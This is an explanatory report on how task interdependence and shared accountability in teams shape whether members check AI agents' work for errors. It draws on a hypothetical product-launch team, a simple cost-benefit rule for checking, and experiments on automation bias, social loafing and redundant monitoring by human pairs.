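# Task interdependence, shared accountability and error checking in teams that use AI

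## What do task interdependence and shared accountability mean in a team that uses AI?

Task interdependence is the degree to which the members of a team need one another's work to do their own. Accountability is the expectation of having to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can reward or penalise it. Both ideas predate artificial intelligence (AI) in the workplace, but they apply to teams that use it because AI systems now write parts of what teams produce and make mistakes that someone on the team has to notice.

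A hypothetical team of five is about to launch a product: a market analyst, an engineer, a designer, a lawyer and a project lead. The team is cross-functional, meaning its members have different specialisms and can judge different parts of the work. They have an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) draft the launch brief. The draft puts the market at 400,000 customers a year, but the figure in the industry survey the agent used is 40,000.

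The market section is an AI contribution, meaning work that an AI system produced and the team may use. Checking it means comparing it with other evidence before relying on it. The analyst could do that in a minute by opening the survey. The engineer might think the number looks large and wonder whether it is right, and the designer has almost nothing to compare it with.

### How the members' tasks fit together

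The usual terms for task interdependence come from the organisation theorist James D. Thompson, who in 1967 distinguished pooled, sequential and reciprocal interdependence. He was describing how work flows between units of an organisation, and Wagner and Hollenbeck apply the same forms to individuals. The launch team could work in any of these three ways.

Under pooled interdependence, team members make their parts separately and somebody combines them. Each of the five members asks the agent for one section, and the project lead pastes the sections into a single file. The 400,000 figure is in the market section, and no other section depends on it.

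In sequential interdependence, one member's output is the next member's input. The analyst passes the market section to the engineer, who plans servers for 400,000 customers. The designer puts that number in the headline, the lawyer reviews the headline as an advertising claim, and the lead sets a budget based on the result.

Reciprocal interdependence means that work passes back and forth. The engineer replies that the servers cannot support 400,000 customers in the first year, so the analyst has the agent redo the forecast for a smaller region. The lawyer then objects to a claim about that region, and the market section goes back to the analyst again.

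These forms need different kinds of coordination. In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) match sequential work with managing hand-offs and reciprocal work with continuous mutual adjustment. Thompson also expected organisations to rely on "task-force or project groupings", such as the launch team, where reciprocal work crosses departmental lines (Nickols, 2019, *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*).

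Thompson treated the forms of interdependence as cumulative, so that sequential work includes pooled work and reciprocal work includes both. Barres and colleagues accordingly label a task by the most demanding form in it. That label can be misleading for a single AI contribution. A team may count as reciprocal because its members argue over the design and the legal claims for weeks, while the AI's market figure sits in an appendix that only the analyst opens. To know who might catch the error, one has to know which members need that figure. Whether they check it depends on how much effort checking takes and what they stand to lose if the figure is wrong.

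There is an older complaint about the typology. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, objected that it supplies only a rank order: reciprocal work involves more interdependence than sequential work, but nobody can say how much more. They proposed an index instead. It sorts the outcomes that matter to a unit by what controls them: the unit's own actions (R), another unit's actions (F), or the way the two units' actions match (B). The unit's dependence is then

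(F² + B²) / (R² + F² + B²)

and runs from 0, for a unit that controls all its own outcomes, to 1, for a unit whose own choices settle nothing by themselves. Suppose the engineer's own choices carry a weight of 4 and the match between the server plan and the analyst's forecast carries a weight of 2. The engineer's dependence on the analyst is 4/20, or 0.2. The analyst's dependence on the engineer may be zero. Dependence can be lopsided in this way, and the person whom a wrong figure would hurt need not be the person who knows enough to spot it.

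Wagner and Hollenbeck describe pooled interdependence as people drawing on a common source, and an AI agent shared by a team is such a source. If the agent keeps the 400,000 in its memory of the project, the number can appear in five sections whose human authors never communicated. The agent can also be a link that some members do not see. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, point to earlier research in which employees treated AI as a private assistant and recipients did not always learn that it had contributed to the work. The engineer may therefore believe that the analyst produced a number that came from the agent.

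Outcome interdependence, which is distinct from task interdependence, is the degree to which members' rewards or penalties depend on what the team achieves jointly. It is high if all five members share a bonus tied to first-year sales, and low if the analyst's bonus depends on how many market sections she finishes. *Structural interdependence in teams* (Courtright, Thurgood and colleagues, 2015) examined both kinds in a meta-analysis of 107 samples and 7,563 teams. Task interdependence was related to performance mainly through how teams planned and carried out their work and through their confidence in themselves, while outcome interdependence was related to it mainly through cohesion and relations between members. The analysis concerns team performance in general and predates today's AI agents, so it supports the distinction but doesn't show which kind of interdependence makes people check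 for errors.

### Who has to answer for the figure

Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task. The analyst is responsible for the market section if the lead assigned it to her. Accountability requires a second party, such as a director who can ask her how the wrong number got in and can reward or penalise her. One person can be responsible and another accountable, as when a junior runs the agent and the analyst explains the result to the director. Felt accountability is how far a person believes they will have to answer for their work, regardless of the formal rules. If no director has ever asked about a number in a launch brief, the analyst may feel very little accountability even with her name on the page.

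*It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026), a paper about model-written software, separates four questions that follow a failure: who introduced the defect, which controls should have caught it, who owed the user a working service and who must restore it. For the brief, the answers might be the agent, the analyst's review, the project lead and the whole team. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, points out that the agent can be the source of the error, but nobody can hold it accountable in a meaningful organisational or legal sense. Accountability therefore falls to the people. Observers assign a person more responsibility when their partner is an AI system than when it is another human, according to *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026). It is harder to say which people are accountable once several agents, tools and supervisors have contributed to the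 work, which *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls a "distributed accountability gap".

Under individual accountability, one identifiable person must answer for a piece of work or a check. Under shared accountability, the members must answer together for the team's result. Shared accountability is easy to confuse with outcome interdependence, but a team can have either without the other. For example, a team bonus can tie everyone's pay to the launch even if no one asks the team to explain its work. A director can also hold all five members accountable for the brief but cut the pay of only the one whose explanation is inadequate.

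The way the work flows does not decide which form of accountability a team has. A manager can combine them freely:

| Task structure | Individual accountability | Shared accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | The analyst alone answers for the market section | All five answer for the assembled brief, including sections they never opened |
| Sequential | The analyst answers for the figure, although four colleagues built on it | All five answer for the error, wherever in the chain it entered |
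| Reciprocal | The project lead answers for a text that all five rewrote | All five answer for the text that all five rewrote |

Authority also varies separately. Barres and colleagues distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control that comes partly from knowing the subject. The project lead may have the right to approve the brief while only the analyst can tell whether the market figure is plausible. This distinction affects any oversight role, meaning any assigned duty to check, approve, stop or correct what an AI system does. A company can give such a role to someone who has the right to reject the brief but cannot tell when it should be rejected.

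### How a team can miss an error in plain sight

Automation bias is relying on an automated system's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is following system output that is wrong, as when the engineer orders servers for 400,000 customers because the agent gave that incorrect figure. An omission error is missing a problem that the system did not flag. For example, if the agent marks doubtful figures in yellow but leaves the 400,000 unmarked, the analyst may check only the yellow figures and miss the error.

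The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes both patterns in aviation and monitoring tasks that used automation other than AI. It also reports automation bias among people who use AI to help with decisions, including medical diagnoses, and says the size of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

Automation bias can affect someone who works alone, but social loafing and diffusion of responsibility occur only when other people are involved. Social loafing is putting less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone, and researchers have looked for it among people who monitor automation in pairs. In the launch team, the lawyer would be loafing if they skimmed the brief because four others were reading it too. Diffusion of responsibility is feeling less obliged to act because others could act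 instead. For example, the engineer might make the effort to read the brief and notice that 400,000 looks high, but leave the error uncorrected because they assume the analyst will deal with it. After the launch, it may be hard to tell which of these failures occurred, since each can result in nobody opening the survey.

### Which teams researchers have studied

Experiments on teams of people and AI seldom resemble the launch team. In their July 2026 review, *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli searched three databases for experiments published before April 2025 and analysed 54 studies from 53 papers. They sorted the studies by form of task interdependence, whether members could swap roles, who led and how communication flowed. Their scheme adds a fourth form of interdependence, called intensive, in which all members interact as a unit, and limits "reciprocal" to exchanges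 between two members. Much of the back-and-forth in a team of five that Thompson would call reciprocal is therefore intensive in their scheme.

Five types had at least three studies each:

| Type | Studies | Members | Interdependence | Roles | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | One human, one AI | Sequential | Distinct | One member |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more | Intensive | Distinct | Distributed |
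| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One human, one AI | Reciprocal | Distinct | One member |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | One human, one AI | Reciprocal | Interchangeable | Distributed |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more | Intensive | Interchangeable | Distributed |

In the most common arrangement, an AI system makes recommendations and a single human analyst makes the decisions. In all, 34 of the studies paired one human with one AI system. Games and classification tasks, such as labelling images, made up just over half of participants' work.

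By a count of the review's coding, 15 studies had more than one human in at least one condition. Only two of them involved work that Hughes and Habli judged would belong to a long-term arrangement: a management course with groups of six to eight students, and a simulation of airport luggage screening with two people. No study had both several humans and several AI systems. No study had pooled interdependence or a manager outside the team either, though both are familiar in offices. Five people who each use the agent for their own section are a pooled team, and a director who approves the brief without working on it is an outside manager.

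The coding scheme also has no category for who must answer for the result, so the review can't be used to tell how many of the experiments made anyone accountable. The review may also have missed relevant work, because Hughes and Habli kept only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, which excludes work on "human-autonomy teaming", and one author did the coding.

Some arrangements are newer than the search. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), a product announcement from June, describes an agent that joins a Slack channel, where anyone present can give it a task. Fortune (2026) reported that colleagues can use it to hand half-finished tasks to one another. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) lists customer-ready marketing material and legal review among the uses inside the company, and this work is similar to preparing a launch brief.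 These sources are mostly a vendor's accounts of its own product. They show that the arrangement exists, but not how well anyone checks the output. In such a channel, the analyst may ask for the market section, the designer may ask for a shorter version, and the lawyer may review a text whose figures no particular colleague requested.

Tests of AI agents do little to fill the gap. Barres and colleagues, two of whom work at the company Mercor, used an AI model to check 522 prominent AI benchmarks for six organisational conditions, including task interdependence, authority and incentives. Only 118 claimed to include any of the six, and almost none included work with colleagues.

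## How does the way tasks depend on one another affect who checks the AI's work?

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied how a team's tasks depend on one another and measured how carefully members reviewed an AI system's output. Any answer is therefore an inference from studies of related questions.

The closest study, *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), examines people who review the output of face-recognition software. It covers only sequential work, in which the reviewer starts after the algorithm has finished. Reviewers' success at catching false matches depended on the algorithm and its security settings, so the same person may check one system well and another poorly.

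Research on larger teams often doesn't report who could see the AI output. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of the literature on human-AI teaming, found that only 20 of 86 papers specified this. Without that information, a reader can't tell which members could have checked the output. The teams studied may also be short-lived. Of the 11 studies in the largest group that Hughes and Habli identified for teams of three or more, 10 used teams that formed for one task and then disbanded. Members of such teams have little time to learn which colleagues usually check things.

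### Losses, mismatches, expertise and beliefs

The workflow can affect who checks the AI's work by changing how much each member loses from an error, whether they have a chance to notice that parts of the work do not fit together, whether they have the expertise to judge those parts, and whether they believe someone else will check.

If the launch team's 400,000 figure is wrong, it would hurt some members more than others. An engineer who has planned servers for 400,000 customers must redo the plan if the true figure is 40,000, while the designer only has to change a headline. If the engineer's section doesn't use the figure, the engineer loses nothing directly, but a bonus tied to first-year sales would still give them a reason to care about the error.

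People often notice an error when it conflicts with something else they know. The engineer writing the server plan might see that the 400,000 customers in the market section would need more servers than the company owns. If an AI agent writes both parts, it can use the same wrong number in each, and there is then no conflict to reveal the error.

Some evidence suggests that people trust AI systems more when the systems agree. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams received answers from two AI systems in each game. Overall, the systems misled teams in 1.7% of the cases in which the humans had started with the correct answer, but this rose above 10% when both systems agreed on a wrong answer. Trusting agreement is often sensible. When both systems gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, compared with an average of 68%. But two sections that draw on the same entry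 in an agent's memory will agree even if the entry is false.

Members can also miss a mismatch because they never see each other's work with the AI. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a 100-minute pilot in which twelve researchers, in three teams, tried to produce empirical papers with several AI tools. Private AI sessions made it harder for the teams to reach a shared understanding, and they generated material faster than they could evaluate it together. The pilot suggests a problem, but it was too small and short to show how common the problem is.

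Noticing that something looks odd is easier than judging whether it is wrong. People who depend on a machine must be able to observe what it is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it, according to earlier work that Choudhuri and colleagues cite in their review. An engineer who receives a finished market section from the analyst can do none of these. The review also cites evidence that transparency can make people accept AI advice whether or not it is correct, so showing the engineer more of the agent's reasoning may not help much.

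Finally, a hand-off can lead each person to assume that the other does the checking. The engineer may assume that the analyst verified the figure before passing it on, and the analyst may assume that anyone who builds on the figure will check it first. The figure can then go unchecked even if neither of them is lazy.

### A simple rule for when a member checks

A small calculation can combine these influences. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and no experiment has tested it on teams that use AI. Suppose a member checks an AI contribution when

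e × d × r × L > c

where

- e is the probability that the contribution contains an error
- d is the chance that the member would find the error by checking
- r is the chance that nobody else would catch it
- L is the member's own loss if the error gets through, in hours
- c is the cost of checking, in hours.

The left side is the hours the member can expect to save by checking. The analyst can look up one suspicious figure in a minute, but suppose that checking the whole market section takes her an hour, so c = 1. Let e = 0.1, d = 0.8 and L = 20. If she believes that nobody else will catch an error, r = 1 and checking saves an expected 0.1 × 0.8 × 1 × 20 = 1.6 hours. That is more than the hour it takes, so she checks. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that someone else will catch the error, r = 0.5 and the expected saving falls to 0.8 hours, so she skips the check.

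Her decision changes at r = 0.625, where the check is worth exactly one hour. She can reach that point without being very confident in her colleagues. If one colleague is as good at finding the error as she is, and she thinks the colleague will check with probability p, then r = 1 − 0.8p, which falls below 0.625 once p exceeds about 0.47. The colleague may be making the same calculation about her, which makes the decision a game between people who could each check.

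The analyst's sensible choice can waste the team's time. If each of the five members would lose 20 hours to the error, the team would lose 100 hours. At r = 0.5, her one-hour check would save the team an expected 4 hours, but she skips it because it would save her only 0.8 hours, less than the hour she would spend on it.

The rule leaves out a lot. People rarely multiply probabilities before opening a survey, and e, d and r are beliefs that may be wrong. A team member with a strong automation bias may act as if e were close to zero. Colleagues with similar training may miss the same errors, which would make r higher than their individual detection rates suggest.

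### The rule in pooled, sequential and reciprocal work

The calculations for the analyst and the engineer depend on how the launch team organises its work. In the table below, e is 0.1 throughout. Because the engineer does not know the survey, they have a smaller chance of finding an error in the market section and need two hours to check it.

| Workflow | Member | d | r | L | c | Value of check | Checks? |
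|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Analyst | 0.8 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Pooled | Engineer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Sequential | Analyst | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20 | 1 | 0.8 | No |
| Sequential | Engineer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 60 | 2 | 0.6 | No |
| Reciprocal, after the engineer objects | Analyst | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Yes |

In the pooled version, the analyst knows that nobody else uses her section, so she can't rely on anyone else to catch its errors. She therefore checks it herself if she bears the loss from a mistake. If the director never asks who wrote the market section and she would lose only 5 hours, checking would save her an average of 0.4 hours, so she skips it too. Pooled work can also leave inconsistencies between sections. The market section might assume 400,000 customers and the legal section 40,000, and the mismatch may go unnoticed unless the project lead compares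 them, because nobody else has a reason to read both.

The sequential version is worse in this example, even though more people depend on the figure. The analyst expects the people who build on it to catch a mistake, which is too optimistic. The engineer stands to lose 60 hours but can't judge the figure well enough to make a check worthwhile. Even if the engineer believed that nobody else would catch the error, checking would save only 1.2 hours on average and take two. If the others behave like the engineer, r is really 1 and the analyst's check would have been worth making.

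A simple remedy is for the engineer to ask the analyst to check, which takes five minutes. If there is an error, the analyst's check has a 0.8 chance of finding it and preventing the engineer's 60-hour loss. On the same assumption about r, the request saves the engineer an expected 2.4 hours, provided the analyst then does the check.

In reciprocal work, the question tends to arise without anyone planning it. When the engineer replies that the servers can't support 400,000 customers, the analyst can look up that one figure instead of searching a whole section for an unknown mistake, so checking takes about six minutes rather than an hour. She also has a reason to raise her estimate of e. But this helps only with errors that conflict with someone else's work. If the agent invents a customer quotation that fits everyone's plans, the brief can go round the team several times without anyone objecting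 to it. The agent may also introduce a new error each time it rewrites a section.

Closer interdependence can therefore lead to more checking or less. Judging by these numbers, the worst arrangement is one where the people who would lose most from a mistake don't know enough to check the AI's work, and the person who does know enough expects them to check it.

### Older evidence on interdependence and effort

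Research on ordinary teams gives some support both to the idea that task interdependence encourages checking and to the idea that it discourages it. In their meta-analysis, Courtright and colleagues linked interdependence to teamwork that includes monitoring progress, the part closest to checking, which slightly favors the first idea. They also linked it to shared confidence, which could reduce checking because a team that trusts its work may see less need to examine it.

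ScienceForWork's *Working together*, a practitioner summary of the meta-analysis, explains that team members who depend on each other become more familiar with each other's capabilities and trust each other more. The summary adds that the effects of interdependence seem stronger in collectivist cultures. Familiarity and trust may have opposite effects on checking. An engineer who knows what the analyst is good at knows whom to ask about the survey, but may also see no need to ask. The meta-analysis did not measure checking, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

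Liden, Wayne and colleagues (2004) studied social loafing in existing work groups and reported that employees whose tasks were more interdependent loafed more. Employees also loafed more when their individual effort was less visible. These associations do not establish that interdependence caused the loafing, and the groups had no AI output to review.

One plausible explanation is that joint work makes it hard to see who did what. The economist Bengt Holmström made a similar point about team production in 1982, arguing that people have less reason to contribute when their individual contributions are hard to observe. Checking is especially hard to observe, because a careful check that finds no errors leaves the document unchanged.

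Interdependence can therefore increase the rework an error causes while reducing the expected personal penalty for missing it. Suppose the analyst's 20-hour loss consists of 5 hours of rework and a penalty worth 15 hours if the director traces the error to her. If all five members have rewritten the text, the chance of tracing it might fall to a third. Her expected loss then drops to 10 hours, her check is worth 0.8 hours even at r = 1, and she skips it. If the closer dependence also raises her rework from 5 hours to 15, her expected loss returns to 20 hours and she checks. Interdependence thus encourages checking only if the added rework outweighs the drop in the expected penalty, and a manager can limit that drop by recording who checked what.

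### What people hand over to an AI agent

In more recent experiments, people work with AI systems that write part of the product. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 online participants to work with another person or with an AI agent built on GPT-4o. Participants had 40 minutes to make ads for a think tank's annual report in a shared workspace, where both partners could send messages, edit text and choose images. The participants produced 11,024 ads.

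People paired with an AI agent made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and sent 56% more messages than people paired with another person. The AI agents contributed 58% of the text, compared with the 50% that partners in human pairs must average. People paired with AI also submitted 50% more ads each. Raters judged their text better, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and their images slightly worse.

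The drop in editing does not necessarily mean that participants took less care, because delegation here is measured as the share of characters typed by the agent. A participant who reads every word the agent has written, compares it with the annual report and approves it unchanged has delegated all the text by this measure, despite having checked it all. Another who rewrites the headline for style but checks none of the agent's claims would be recorded as delegating less.

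Some details of the experiment bear on checking. When participants praised the agent's work, its share of the text rose by 6.6 percentage points over the surrounding minutes. Praise had no significant effect of this kind in human pairs. This fits the idea that a few good results lower a person's estimate of e and lead them to hand over more, although they may also do so because the agent really is good at the task.

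The approval step also differed. In human pairs, both partners had to confirm each submission. The AI agent could do everything except submit an ad, so one person alone submitted each ad from a human-AI pair. Ju and Aral did not count the mistakes that either arrangement let through, and they had no condition in which people worked alone. The experiment varied the type of partner but not the workflow, so it can't isolate the effect of interdependence.

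### One specialist with AI, or two specialists

The other large experiment comes closer to the launch team because it involved professionals from different departments. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company. The later journal version gives the number as 791. In a one-day virtual workshop in 2024, participants worked alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair combined someone from research and development (R&D) with someone from the commercial side. Participants developed ideas for real problems in their own business units, and expert evaluators scored the ideas without knowing which condition they came from.

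The journal version gives these average differences in quality, measured in standard deviations from people who worked alone without AI:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | +0.37 |
| Two people | +0.24 | +0.39 |

Pairs with AI did not differ significantly from pairs without it (p = 0.242). One person with AI did about as well as a pair, so a manager might conclude that the second person is no longer needed.

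However, these scores do not measure checking. An evaluator can give a high mark to a persuasive proposal that contains a false market figure, especially if nobody gave the evaluator the survey. A pair might also spend an hour removing errors that do not affect its score. Warwick Business School's *AI-Team*, an account by a member of the research team, says that AI often supplied more than 75% of a proposal's content, but cautions that this does not necessarily mean people adopted the suggestions uncritically.

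To measure checking, researchers would have to put known errors into the AI's output and record who looked for evidence and who corrected the errors. Both experiments kept detailed logs of what participants did, which might show when someone questioned a claim. But without known errors, the logs can't show how many mistakes people missed.

The same experiment raises a longer-term worry about expertise. Without AI, R&D staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but with AI both groups produced more balanced proposals. A commercial specialist can now use AI to write a passable technical section, but may not be able to tell when it is wrong.

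Suppose an engineer has a d of 0.8 for errors in the server plan and the analyst has a d of 0.2. The company lets the analyst write the plan with the agent, and no engineer sees it. Under the rule, her check is worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 × 20 = 0.4 hours. The check takes an hour, so she skips it even though she knows nobody else will look. The plan still appears to combine both kinds of expertise, although the company has removed the overlap between them.

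The loss may be smaller if the analyst asks the agent to explain the plan, which might teach her enough to spot some errors. Specialists could also use the time AI saves them to review one another's work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* found that AI mainly improved the ideas people generated rather than how accurately they chose among them, so human judgement still had a part in evaluation. But its one-day workshop can't show whether people who spend years writing in another field become better judges of work in it, or whether their colleagues in that field get less practice.

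A smaller laboratory experiment suggests that keeping members' ways of working different can help. *Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity* studied 60 two-person teams and found that productivity was highest when members had unequal access to AI, partly because they brought more diverse thinking to the task. A member who has not used the agent might also be better able to question its figures, but this is conjecture because the experiment measured output rather than error checking.

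### When nobody on the team can confirm what the AI says

A team can also lose its ability to check the AI's work if the AI holds information that no member has. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* with 215 students in 81 teams. Each team had to choose the best of several candidates for an airline pilot job. The researchers gave members different information, so that each member's facts pointed to a poor candidate and only the combined facts pointed to the best one. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Every member received a bonus if the team chose correctly, so the team also had outcome interdependence.

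There were three arrangements:

- Three people worked without AI.
- Three people worked with a chatbot that held all the information spread across the team.
- Two people worked with a chatbot that held only part of the information, including facts neither of them had.

Teams whose chatbot had all the information made more accurate decisions than teams without AI, but teams whose chatbot had only its own separate part of the information did not. These teams were more suspicious of the chatbot and made poorer use of the information it provided.

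Zercher and colleagues connect this to social validation, meaning that people rely on information someone else can confirm. When the chatbot knew only what the humans collectively knew, at least one member could recognise each of its facts. In the other arrangement, the chatbot had facts that no member knew, so nobody could confirm them and members could mistake them for errors. The University of Mannheim's *AI as a Team Member* makes the strong claim that people trust AI-generated information only if they can verify it against their own knowledge.

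That claim is hard to reconcile with automation bias, though the settings may explain some of the difference. The students knew that each member held unique facts and that there was one best candidate, so they had good reason to examine everyone's contributions. A launch team that receives a fluent market section late on a Friday may examine it less closely. The comparison is also flawed because the teams with the partly informed chatbot had two humans rather than three, although the researchers adjusted for this.

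The chatbot was given accurate information in both arrangements. The experiment therefore shows that teams can fail to use true information they cannot confirm, but not how often they would have caught a false statement. The launch team faces both problems if only the agent has read the survey, because the analyst's colleagues then have no better grounds for accepting the correct figure of 40,000 than the wrong figure of 400,000. If the analyst has read it too, she can tell which is correct.

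## Do two people watching the same automated system catch more errors than one?

In experiments, pairs who watched the same automated system mostly did no better than one person, except when each partner expected feedback on their own performance. A second examination of the same work, made in parallel with the first or after it, is called a redundant check. Crews of aircraft and large ships use this kind of check when two people monitor an autopilot. A company that worries about depending on one analyst might likewise give the launch team a second, who has also read the industry survey, and have both examine the market section.

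### What the second person should add

Suppose one analyst finds 70% of the errors in the AI's work and misses 30%. If a second analyst is equally good and their misses are independent, the second will also miss 30% of the errors that the first one missed. Both then miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the errors, and the pair finds the rest:

1 − 0.3² = 0.91

If n independent checkers each find a share p of the errors, together they will find 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Three checkers who each find 70% will find 97.3% between them. Cymek (2024) gives the same figures in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* but cautions that people who do a job redundantly are seldom independent, because they usually know someone else is doing it too.

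Knowing this may lead them to put in less effort. The two analysts may also miss the same errors, either because they had the same training or because some errors are hard for anyone to see. If each person misses a share q, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

q² + ρq(1 − q)

The table below applies this to the two analysts, using hypothetical numbers to show how the gain can shrink.

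| | Each person finds | The pair finds |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort, independent misses | 70% | 91% |
| Full effort, misses correlated at 0.30 | 70% | 85% |
| Detection down by a quarter, independent misses | 52.5% | 77% |
| Detection down by a quarter, misses correlated at 0.30 | 52.5% | 70% |

The two problems together cancel the gain here, though neither would by itself, so the company's two analysts find no more errors than one found alone.

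Adding still more people can make things worse. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, recount an argument from Sagan's 2004 paper on nuclear security. If each new person makes everyone about 15% less reliable, teams of two or three still beat one person, but larger teams eventually do worse. Suppose each member of the launch team would find 70% of the errors alone, and each added colleague lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points. Two people would then find 80% of the errors between them, three 78%, four 68% and all five only 41%.

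There is some evidence that people's mistakes overlap. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, compared individual diagnoses with majority votes. Without AI, individuals were right 67.8% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, majority votes would have been right 75.6% of the time, but they reached only 70.5%, about a third of the expected gain. Access to an AI system during the task made people's remaining mistakes less alike. The AI may have corrected the mistakes that most people made, leaving those more particular to each person. Majority voting is a different task from watching a machine, though, and a shared tool could give everyone the same wrong answer.

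### Two-person crews in a flight simulator

NASA supported some of the early experiments on monitoring in pairs. Skitka's final report on that work, *Automation*, describes two experiments with students who used a simple flight simulator.

In the first study, 80 students each worked alone. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate but the aid was not. It failed to announce six of the 100 events, and six of its recommendations contradicted the instruments.

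Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, even though the correct information was on the screen. The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who did not.

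Afterwards, Skitka asked the students with the aid whether it had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly tended to make more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. This resembles diffusion of responsibility, except that the students were leaving the job to a machine. Because the researchers measured attitudes after the task, the correlations can't show that off-loading caused the errors. But they suggest that a person with an automated aid may feel less responsible even without a colleague.

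Skitka then tested whether a colleague would help. Two people have more chances to notice a problem, and people often do simple, familiar tasks better in company. But Harkins and Szymanski found in 1989 that people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone.

The crew experiment had 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot flew the aircraft and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the instruments while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Skitka told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

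She also tested two kinds of remedy, training and prompts. In training, some crews were told that they could verify the aid's recommendations, and others that they must. A third group was told that they must, and also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" with every recommendation.

Overall, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations. A second person made no significant difference to either number, nor did the instruction to verify or the "Verify" prompt. The explanation of the errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors:

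| Training | Commission errors out of six |
|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Must verify, with an explanation of the errors | 2.59 |

A likely reason for the difference is that a wrong recommendation appears on the screen, which reminds a person who knows about commission errors to check it. When the aid fails to announce an event, the person gets no such reminder, even from the "Verify" prompt, which appeared only with recommendations.

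The second person may still have helped slightly, even though the difference was not significant. People working alone missed an average of 1.85 of six events, or 31%, so two people checking independently would both have missed only about 0.6. A difference that large would probably have shown up with 48 crews on each side, but a small one might not have. The pair's division of labour may also have limited the benefit, because a co-pilot who noticed something had to look up from the arithmetic and alert the pilot, who alone could respond.

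A companion simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center used pilots rather than students. The pilots also made these errors when working in crews, but the study had no one-person crews for comparison. Skitka's experiment didn't record how often people looked at the gauges, so it can't show whether the partners loafed or overlooked the same events.

### Partners in a simulated chemical plant

In two early experiments, researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin found that people checked an automated system less when they believed a partner was also checking it (Domeinski and colleagues, 2007; Manzey and colleagues, 2013). The researchers did not compare a pair's combined checks with one person's, so it remained unclear whether a second person still helped.

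Cymek and colleagues made that comparison with 36 participants, nearly all students, in a simulated control room. Participants did mental arithmetic to order chemicals, changed the fluid in a cooling system and monitored an automated system that controlled reaction chambers. The system might display "temperature high" and propose to lower the temperature. To check this fully, participants had to click two buttons and read the underlying data. They had five seconds to start a check before the next chamber was due, so checking competed with the other two jobs.

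Some participants worked alone. The others met a partner, who then monitored the same system from the other side of a partition. The researchers told the partners not to talk, and neither could see what the other had found. The researchers also said that only the team's result would count, and that an error caught by one would count for both.

People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while people with a partner checked 85. Pairs together covered 125, counting every diagnosis that at least one partner had checked. This was not significantly more than the 112 for one person. In such a small experiment, a real gain of that size could easily go undetected.

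Two people working independently would together have covered about 137 diagnoses if each had checked 112, and about 119 if each had checked 85. The pairs covered slightly more than 119, so the shortfall seems to come from reduced effort rather than from both partners skipping the same diagnoses.

The partners' effort also declined slightly over the 48 minutes, while people working alone checked a little more as time went on. The pairs' early advantage later nearly disappeared. Yet people with partners did not report feeling significantly less motivated or less responsible for the result. A manager who asks the two analysts whether they are still trying might therefore learn very little.

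The automation never failed in this experiment, so it can't show how many errors the missing checks would have let through. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) included failures. In two experiments, participants monitored and cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks. They worked under one of three arrangements:

- Some worked alone.
- Some had a partner and expected an evaluation of the team's performance only.
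- Some had a partner and expected feedback on their individual performance after the experiment.

People who expected only a team evaluation made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone (for example, six if a person working alone found eight). Even when both partners' findings were combined, the teams did not outperform one person.

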